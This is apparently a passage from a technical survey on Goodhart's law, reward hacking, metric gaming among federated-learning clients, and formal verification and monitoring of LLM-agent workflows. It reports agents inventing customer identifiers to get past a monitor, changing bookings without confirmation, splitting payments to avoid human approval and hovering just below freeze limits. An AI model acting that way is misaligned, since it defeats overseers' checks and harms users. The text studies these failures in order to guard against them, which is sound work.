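| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

If G and ξ follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, the expected goal above a high threshold is approximately

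(Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2Cov(G, ξ)) × m

Suppose the goal has a variance of 4, the discrepancy has a variance of 1, and the two are independent. This case is benign because the expected goal is about 0.8m, so it keeps growing with the threshold m. The correlation still tends to zero, because the remaining options all have high scores and small differences between those scores are a poor guide to the goal.

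Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for goals that vary more than the discrepancy. It can fail without that condition. If the goal has a variance of 1, the discrepancy has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m. Selecting higher scores then makes the true result worse without limit, even though both quantities are normally distributed.

Extreme scores are more dangerous if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but not negligible. A very high score is then more likely to come from a very large discrepancy than from an excellent result. In one example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large discrepancies also tend to occur where the goal is low. With one choice of parameters, the expected goal among options scoring above a very high threshold m is about 1/m². The goal averages 1 over all options, but only about 0.0001 among those scoring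 above 100.

In this example a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, the opposite of what happens when the goal and the discrepancy are independent. It therefore matters which options large errors affect, as well as how often they occur. The labels "strong" and "weak" also need care. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses "strong" for a negative correlation between score and goal among the top scores, and Majka and El-Mhamdi classify their result for independent errors as weak.

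If the discrepancy ξ never exceeds B, the goal is always at least M − B, whatever the distribution of ξ. In a boat race, capping the total bonus points would limit ξ this way, provided the rest of the score measured racing accurately.

### Qualities that the score leaves out

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities the designer values, only some of which the score measures. The agent behaves as if a measured quality had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one had weight (1 − λ)w. Here w is the quality's true weight, r is its weight in the score, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the score influences the agent's behaviour.

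Suppose speed and safety both have a true weight of 1, the score measures only speed, also with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent then gives speed a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into speed and 20% into safety, although an equal split would be best. The total true value falls about 5%, from 1.41 to 1.34.

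Wang and Huang prove that an agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the designer would choose, and that under mild conditions it puts in less. The result follows from the model's assumption that the score influences the agent but does not measure every quality. The loss can still be small, as the example shows.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in new ways. If half of all pairs matter, 10 tools create at least 32.5 qualities to check and 100 tools create at least 2,575. An evaluator who can check three qualities per tool covers up to 92% of them with 10 tools and 12% with 100. They conclude that the distortion grows too, but their first theorem does not prove this, because most of the unchecked interactions might be unimportant, and the model would then predict little harm from neglecting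 them.

### Paying for progress on a sealed test

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, analyse a reward that an agent cannot inflate by going round in circles. They study agents that get paid for becoming better at predicting data. The designer sets aside a test, the sealed audit, which the agent cannot inspect or influence. After each training step, the agent receives

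r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

where E(θ_t) is the average prediction error of the model θ_t on the audit. If the error goes from 5 to 4, then 4.5, then 3, the agent receives 1, −0.5 and 1.5. These add up to 2, the total reduction in error. The intermediate values always cancel out, just as they do in potential-based shaping, so the agent cannot keep earning reward unless its model keeps improving.

In practice the audit contains a finite number of questions, n, and its result may differ from the model's true error. If that difference is at most Δ for every model the agent could reach, the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ. This limit does not grow with the number of training steps, since only the first and last measurements count. For N possible models and errors between 0 and R, with probability at least 1 − δ,

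Δ ≤ R √(log(2N/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 models, errors of up to 4.6, 512 questions and 95% confidence, the possible excess 2Δ is about 0.94. A hundred times as many questions would reduce it to 0.094. Mittal and Gupta checked the cancellation and the 2Δ limit in Lean, but the formula for Δ relies on a standard statistical argument outside that proof.

They also tested what happens when a designer departs from the assumptions:

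| Departure | How it breaks the guarantee | Result in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is not charged for getting worse | It can forget something, relearn it and collect the reward again | Reward exceeded the net improvement by 1.49 |
| The agent chooses the data for the test | There is no fixed test to improve on | Measured progress was about 40 times the progress on the audit |
| The agent trains on the audit questions | It memorises the answers | Reward of 2.39 while the true error rose by 1.50 |
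| The agent gets exact results from the same audit again and again | It can infer what raises the result | The excess was 3.24, against a calculated limit of 1.64 |

The last result is consistent with the theorem because a model flexible enough to fit the peculiarities of one set of questions has a much larger Δ. For a large neural network, the guarantee may be useless. Simple precautions, such as rounding the results or drawing a fresh sample of questions each time, kept the excess below the limit.

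The identity also holds only for undiscounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that reduces its error by 1 and then forgets what it learned on the next step earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for no lasting improvement.

In a test with 24 learnable types of puzzle and eight types of pure noise, an agent that used the audit reward to help decide what to study spent 22% of its time on noise, compared with 50% for an agent rewarded for prediction errors. But the first agent's final accuracy was 38.7%, only slightly above the 37.6% of an agent that chose at random. The theorem rules out rewards for false progress but does not guarantee fast learning. It also assumes that the audit measures what the designer cares about. For example, a sealed test of how many bonuses a boat can collect would reward real progress at the wrong task.

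### Several agents with a shared score

In federated learning, several organisations, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the model, the clients compute updates from their own data, and the server merges and evaluates the updates. Clients whose payment depends on a public test may tune their updates to score well on it, even if this makes the model perform worse in real use.

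*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines metric gaming as a change by one client that raises the score without improving true performance. This resembles the definition of hackability, except that the other clients' behaviour stays fixed. A small example shows what this can miss. Each cell gives the shared score and then the true performance.

| | Client 2 is honest | Client 2 tunes to the test |
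|---|---|---|
| Client 1 is honest | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Client 1 tunes to the test | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |

If only one client tunes its update, the two updates conflict, and both the model's score and its true performance fall. A change by one client therefore always moves the score and the true performance in the same direction. But if both clients tune their updates, the score rises from 3 to 4 and the true performance falls from 3 to 2. When the clients are paid according to the score, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to be honest and another for both to tune, and both earn more when they tune.

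Kim and colleagues measure the opportunities for gaming with a manipulability index, the largest value of

max(ΔM, 0) / (max(ΔW, 0) + ε)

over all changes by a single client. Here ΔM is the change in the score, ΔW is the change in true performance, and ε is a small positive constant. At either equilibrium, a client who switches alone lowers the score, so the index is zero even when both clients are gaming it. In general, the index is zero only if no client can raise the score at all, even by honestly improving the model.

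Another of their measures, the Price of Gaming, does capture the loss. It is the fraction of honest clients' true performance that is lost in a gaming equilibrium, here (3 − 2)/3, or one third. To calculate it in advance, the designer has to find the gaming equilibria, and checking changes by one client at a time may not reveal them.

### Sanctions that also discourage cooperation

To deter gaming, the server can penalize a client by α for each violation it expects to detect. Kim and colleagues prove that a large enough α deters a single client from gaming if gaming leads to more detected violations than some alternative. This is a weak form of incentive compatibility because it assumes that the other clients keep to their honest baseline. In the two-client example, the calculation suggests that no penalty is necessary, since neither client would start gaming alone.

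Cooperation can also be useful, for instance when clients share information that improves the model. Kim and colleagues therefore define a second threshold, above which sanctions discourage helpful cooperation too. They state that it is never lower than the sanction needed to stop gaming. Their proof does not establish this, because it allows the range between the two thresholds to be "possibly empty". The following numbers meet its assumptions and contradict the claim:

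| Behaviour | Payoff before sanctions | Expected detected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work alone | 3 | 0.1 |
| Gaming | 5 | 0.5 |
| Helpful cooperation | 4 | 0.6 |

Agents gain more from gaming than from honest work until α reaches 2/0.4 = 5, but they stop gaining from cooperation when α exceeds 1/0.5 = 2. This could happen if auditors mistake shared information for collusion. Any sanction strong enough to stop gaming then also stops cooperation, so the designer needs better audits instead of larger penalties.

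Their test of whether a coalition benefits has a similar gap. As written, it calculates each member's payoff as if the other members had not changed their behaviour. It would therefore give the two clients who tune their updates together a score of 1 each instead of 4, so it misses coalitions that profit only by acting jointly.

Their results on participation do cover a whole population, under the simplifying assumption that all clients expect the same benefit from taking part and differ only in how much they require. If a share x of clients participates in one round, the share in the next is F(x). Participation settles at a single level from any starting point if F always shrinks the difference between two shares by at least some fixed factor. For example, with F(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x, participation always approaches 40%.

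Without that condition, a small shock can drive participation to zero. If F(x) = 3x² − 2x³, participation starting at 55% grows towards 100%, but participation starting at 45% falls to 42.5% in the next round and then towards zero. A sanction that drives away a few clients could therefore cause many more to leave. Kim and colleagues suggest monitoring participation and automatically switching to safer rules if it falls, but their guarantee for the switch depends on knowing how participation responds under both sets of rules.

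### From one agent to many

The hackability theorem applies directly to a team if one program controls all its members, because the team has a single policy. Agents that randomise independently cannot produce every joint policy. For example, two boats that each toss their own coin cannot choose at random which one circles and also guarantee that exactly one does. The set of joint policies that independent agents can produce contains no open set, so the theorem does not cover it. Skalse and colleagues give only a partial account of infinite sets without an open subset.

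Early stopping extends to a centrally controlled team in the same way. If each agent learns separately, however, the guarantee does not apply, because it assumes a fixed environment and each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Majka and El-Mhamdi's results do not depend on who produces the options, but to use them a designer would need to know how scores and true results vary across the joint behaviours the agents might choose.

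The cancellation behind the sealed audit holds for any sequence of models, whoever updates them. If a server pays each client in turn for the change its update makes to the audit result, the payments add up to the total improvement, provided the server can also collect from clients who make the model worse. Otherwise, one client can raise the error by 1 and leave without paying, and a partner can then repair the damage and collect 1. The pair earns a reward for no improvement, and they can do it again if the first client can return under a new name.

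## Rules for groups of language-model agents

When a server pays its clients for improving a shared model, its designers can predict the clients' behaviour only if they know that the clients want the money. A payoff function states how much an agent values each outcome. Nobody can write one down for an agent that runs on a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. The agent's behaviour depends on its training and on instructions in ordinary language, and it may change after a small change in wording or an update to the model. Companies nevertheless let groups of these agents book flights, pay bills and edit databases. The agents do this through tools, which are functions they call by writing a request in a fixed format.

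Without payoffs, a designer cannot calculate a fine or look for an equilibrium. As with fair exchange, rules that work for every possible set of preferences must work in every possible run, so a proof has to cover anything the agents might write.

### No payment before approval

A language model can produce endless texts, but the software around it turns them into a limited number of actions. The usual method, which Fang (2026) describes in *AgentVerify*, is to model the surrounding workflow as a finite-state machine, treat the language model as an oracle inside it (here, a component that may return any answer), and check formulas of linear temporal logic on the result. *Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents* (2023) was an early step in this direction, with a machine that checked one agent's steps against such a formula. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from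 Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) also uses oracle answers to represent human decisions, clock times and the order in which agents act.

Suppose a drafting agent prepares an invoice, a person approves or rejects it, and a paying agent sends the money.

| State | What can happen | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | An agent edits the invoice | Draft |
| Draft | An agent asks for approval | Waiting |
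| Waiting | The person approves | Approved |
| Waiting | The person rejects | Draft |
| Approved | An agent edits the invoice | Draft |
| Approved | An agent pays | Paid |

The rule "no payment before approval" becomes

approved R ¬paid

with the same "releases" operator as in the oxygen-tank example. To check it, the designer deletes the state "Approved" and searches for everything that the agents can still reach from "Draft". They can reach only "Draft" and "Waiting", so every run that ends in a payment includes an approval. The argument does not depend on what the agents want or write. It covers a model that makes mistakes, one that follows instructions somebody has hidden in an invoice, and two agents that work together against the owner. If the payment tool also worked in "Draft", the search would find a violation in one step.

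Suppose the designer lets agents correct typing errors after approval without going back to "Draft". The formula is still true, but an agent can get approval for 100, change the amount to 10,000 and pay. The formula includes the approval but not the amount approved, so the designer needs a stronger one that compares the amount approved with the amount paid.

The proof also assumes that the software rejects a payment request in "Draft". *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves this kind of claim about actual code. It assumes that the model may emit any action of a type the framework accepts, and uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the layer around the model enforces the policy for every such action. Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework.

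Another approach includes the neural network itself in the model. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) does this for groups of agents controlled by feed-forward or recurrent networks. Fang considers this approach intractable for large language models, which is why the oracle method leaves the network out. But Fang's test of the oracle method is weak. It used 15 invented scenarios, and the program judged 13 correctly, one more than a simpler check did.

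### Finding unguarded paths

Developers rarely draw a state table by hand, so several programs extract one from their code. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) does this for four popular frameworks. To check that a person always reviews a sensitive action, it deletes all the human steps and searches for a remaining path to that action. Xavier and colleagues tested it on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. Five had structural defects, such as a step with no way out, and ten had no human step. Structural checks on a graph with 5,000 steps took about a tenth of a second.

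The check would succeed even if a rejected invoice could go on to payment, because it tests only whether every path includes a human step, not whether the person approved. For one framework, the program also recognises human steps by the word "human" in their names, so a developer's choice of name can change the result.

In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks and classified 783 as faults in the workflow's logic. About a quarter of these faults were visible in the shape of the workflow's graph. The others depended on what the steps do, as when two agents write to the same place and one result silently disappears. On 135 faulty workflows, their program found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It also found 36 previously unknown faults in real workflows. The program is useful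 to developers, but it looks for known patterns, so a report without warnings does not prove that a workflow is safe.

### Several agents at once

The invoice table treats every action as instantaneous, but a real agent spends seconds or minutes generating its answer between reading a record and acting on it. The paying agent might read an approved invoice for 100 and still be writing its request when the drafting agent changes the amount. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) models reading, generating and writing as separate phases and proves that certain ways of managing shared memory prevent such errors. A program checked all 274 parts of the proofs. In live tests, supervisors withdrew plans that other agents might already have relied on, and the verified software prevented the resulting errors in all 120 sessions where this happened.

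Preventing agents from acting on outdated information takes more text. One method used about 8% more on one of the test workloads, while locking records used 1.6 to 2.3 times as much. Khan's proofs assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, whereas the oracle method allows any output.

Agents can also block one another. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents sit around a table with five forks, and each needs the two beside it. When they acted simultaneously without communicating, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced both. A classical rule prevents deadlock by numbering the forks and making every agent take its lower-numbered fork first. In a deadlock, each agent would hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one, so the numbers would have to rise all the way around the table and back to the first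 fork, which is impossible. Software can enforce the rule by refusing requests made in the wrong order.

The rule does not guarantee that everyone eats, because an agent that may do anything may keep both forks forever. The oracle method can therefore prove that progress always remains possible, but to prove that it will happen, the designer has to assume something about the agents or force them to release the forks after a time limit. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its method generates each agent's program from a chart of the whole conversation, which rules out deadlock even if a model writes the chart while the system is running, but the paper leaves the handling of model calls that never return for future work.

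### A customer who will not say yes

The simplest way to enforce a state table is to offer the model only the tools allowed in the current state. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested this on an airline's rule that agents must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The protocol has two states. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" unlocks the tools that change data, and any other message locks them again. To put the agents under pressure, simulated customers at first refused to confirm and told the agent to "just do it and stop asking".

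| | Standard agent | Agent with locked tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5: runs with an unconfirmed change | 29 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5: tasks completed | 112 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1: runs with an unconfirmed change | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1: tasks completed | 20 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

Sikaroudi points out that the zeros follow from the design, because the lock and the violation count use the same test for "yes". The informative figures are the standard agent's violations and the fairly small differences in completed tasks. The standard agent never broke the rule with cooperative customers. An ordinary test would have missed most of the violations. In the first series with Haiku, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

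The lock has the same weakness as the invoice formula. A "yes" unlocks every tool that changes data, including tools for changes the agent never mentioned, and so does "yes, but not that one". Enforcement software can also contain errors. When one agent hands work to another, Sikaroudi's library splits the spending limit between them. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could raise its own limit by delegating.

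### What agents do within the rules

A proof over all outputs corresponds to the empty coalition in ATL, because the property holds whatever the agents do. The property therefore holds with any number of Byzantine agents and any collusion, as long as the agents can use only the actions in the model. The equilibrium proofs for fines and payment channels needed much more information and established weaker guarantees.

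Proving that agents cannot break a rule does not predict which legal actions they will choose. Suppose a person must approve payments above 500, and an agent has to settle a bill of 2,000 quickly. The agent can make five payments of 400, which obeys the rule but keeps the person from ever seeing the bill. An agent could also describe a doubtful invoice so favourably that the person approves it. Rational verification could predict such behaviour, but only if the designer knew what the agents were trying to achieve.

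Blocking an agent's unsafe actions may also leave it with no useful action to take. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them, they invented customer identifiers to get past the checks. The experiment used two fairly small models, and nobody has replicated it. Enforcement does not have to reduce task completion, however. Another system in the survey replaces a forbidden tool call with a legal one instead of only blocking it. With GPT-5, this system raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

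### Checking negotiations message by message

When agents with different owners negotiate, the designer usually wants a good deal as well as a safe one. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds rules to Agent2Agent, a standard that covers how agents communicate but not whether their negotiations are fair or efficient. The rules list the permitted messages for each type of negotiation and set conditions on them. In an auction, for example, only the auctioneer may see a bid before bidding closes. A program between the agents rejects messages that break a condition and flags suspicious ones, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one.

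This program checks only the messages that agents actually send, not the other conversations they could have. It therefore can't detect a loophole until an agent uses it, and even then it detects the loophole only if one of the conditions covers it.

In the bargaining test, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. Agent 1 values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, while agent 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. If each takes all of the good it prefers, their joint value is 400, the maximum. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but gives only 300, or 75% of the maximum. The table shows the average percentage of the maximum achieved in negotiations that ended in a deal, with about 30 negotiations per cell.

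| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Message rules | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Message rules and checks | 78.2% | 82.8% |

In free conversation, both models did barely better than an equal split. The message rules helped the larger model find some of the available gains, and every negotiation ended in a deal under either form of the rules. The checks mainly made results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation from 15 to 8 percentage points for the smaller model and from 7 to 6 for the larger.

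The second test was a second-price auction with bidders who valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest-value bidder won all 30 auctions with each model. It bid exactly 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1, where its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao rightly conclude that incentive compatibility does not automatically carry over to language-model agents. However, the misreports were harmless here if the losers bid honestly, since any bid above 65 then wins at the same price. The checking program cannot detect misreports because it receives bids but not values.

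In a third test, three agents had to agree on how to divide five tasks, and they succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts. Both Llama models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these results do not show how rationally current models negotiate.

### Simulating what a proof leaves open

Suppose a designer has proved that the software freezes every agent whose measured harm exceeds a limit. How much harm do agents do just below it? Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, study such questions by simulation. Their program gives each interaction a score v between −1 and 1, with a weight of 0.4 for progress on the task and 0.2 each for little rework, few objections from checkers, and continued engagement by the other agent. It converts the score into a probability that the interaction was beneficial:

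p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

Their harm measure, which they call toxicity, is the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions.

A pass mark discards most of this information. Suppose an interaction passes if p is at least 0.5. One agent's p stays at 0.85, while another's falls from 0.85 to 0.55. Both pass every time, but the second agent's harm measure triples from 0.15 to 0.45. In a companion experiment, a simulated agent gradually cut its costs by 98% over 579 interactions. It still passed every pass-or-fail test, while the continuous measures showed its quality falling.

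In another scenario, some agents deliberately stayed just below the freezing limit. A proof that the freeze works would still have been correct, but harm rose to 0.353, compared with 0.300 in the baseline, and no run met the designers' criteria for success. Total payoff was the highest of all seven scenarios.

Simulation can also show what a rule costs. Each row below changes one setting and leaves everything else the same.

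| Change | Harm measure | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on transactions rises from 0 to 30% | 0.294 → 0.313 | 136 → 72 |
| Audits rise from none to half of all interactions | 0.299 → 0.300 | 112 → 107 |
| Freezing limit falls from 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 → 0.300 | 147 → 109 |
| Agents pay for all the harm they are expected to cause, instead of none | 0.315 → 0.315 | 262 → −68 |

Aiersilan and Savitt emphasise that strict rules cut the total payoff by 40% without reducing harm, but that comparison also changes the agents and their payoffs, so the table is better evidence. Even so, most of these agents follow fixed scripts, so a tax takes their money but they cannot respond to it. The figures therefore measure how much such agents lose under the rules, not whether the rules would deter agents that adapt. In a companion simulation where the system could adjust which interactions it accepted,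 harm fell by 34% and much of the lost payoff returned.

The continuous score is still a proxy, so it can almost certainly be gamed. Even a perfect interaction, with v = 1, gets a p of only 0.88, so it counts as 12% harmful. In tests with Claude models, agents told to be safe scored slightly worse than others because the program counted their cautious wording as a lack of cooperation. An agent trained on this score might learn to sound enthusiastic.

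### From ordinary language to a formula

Rules for these agents usually begin as sentences in a company policy, which somebody has to translate into formulas. *Agentproof* includes an example policy named "Deploy approval". Under Xavier and colleagues' definitions, its formula requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one, so a team can satisfy it by deploying first and getting approval afterwards.

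"No payment before approval" is ambiguous too. The formula in the invoice example accepts one approval followed by two payments, but most companies would want an approval for each payment. A designer can find such differences by writing a few short runs, deciding which ones the rule should forbid, and testing the formula on them. The people who wrote the policy don't need to know logic for this.

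Language models can do the translation, but a formula with correct grammar may have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that GPT-4o wrote valid planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a widely used successor to the STRIPS notation, in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% matched the description. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. For temporal logic, more than 90% of formulas were valid, but no study in the survey got the rate of wrong meanings below 10% on open-ended tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better. Any remaining errors are still dangerous because a model checker can confirm a formula without detecting that it has the wrong meaning.

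Moon and Varshney have agents write both the specification and the proof, and restrict the information the agents share to avoid specifications that any program would satisfy. This guards against trivial theorems, but a nontrivial specification can still misstate the policy.

### How much a proof can assure

Researchers disagreed about the value of such proofs before language-model agents existed. *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) distinguishes verification, which checks software against its specification, from validation, which checks the specification against what users need. Winikoff sees a role for formal methods but considers verification too narrow on its own, and proposes combining proofs with tests. At the time, researchers were verifying toy programs, such as a six-line program for a negotiation between three agents.

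Winikoff's example is a robot that clears rubbish from a grid. The proof defines a measure of the remaining work and shows that the robot's actions reduce it to zero. However, the specification refers to the robot's record of the rubbish, not to the rubbish itself. If somebody drops litter in a cell that the robot has already checked, the robot still meets its specification when its record shows no rubbish, even though the litter remains on the floor.

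In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues propose a much more ambitious use of proofs. Their framework has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the invoice system, the world model would have to include the supplier, the bank and the person who approves payments, as well as the workflow.

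Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. He argued that nobody can model or measure people, other living organisms or societies accurately enough to get strong guarantees about the threats that matter most, and that AI is unlikely to remove this obstacle in time.

The proposal partly answers this objection. The model can include uncertainty, and the verifier can put an upper limit on the probability of harm, so the proposal requires neither an exact world model nor absolute certainty. Supporters also suggest monitoring the system during use and switching to a simpler, safer controller if observations contradict the model. These measures help with known uncertainties, but the calculated limit is still wrong if the model omits an important way of causing harm and the monitor does not notice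 in time.

By 2026, AI agents could write long machine-checked proofs, as the economics libraries in Lean show, so the labour of proving is a much weaker objection than it was in 2024. Easier proofs do little to validate a world model. Moon and Varshney avoid that problem and get a strong guarantee by ending their proof at the boundary of the software, where the designer can list every type of action. The proof can establish that no payment leaves without a recorded approval. To prove that the approved payments are legitimate, a designer would need a reliable model of how people judge invoices that a language model has written to persuade them.
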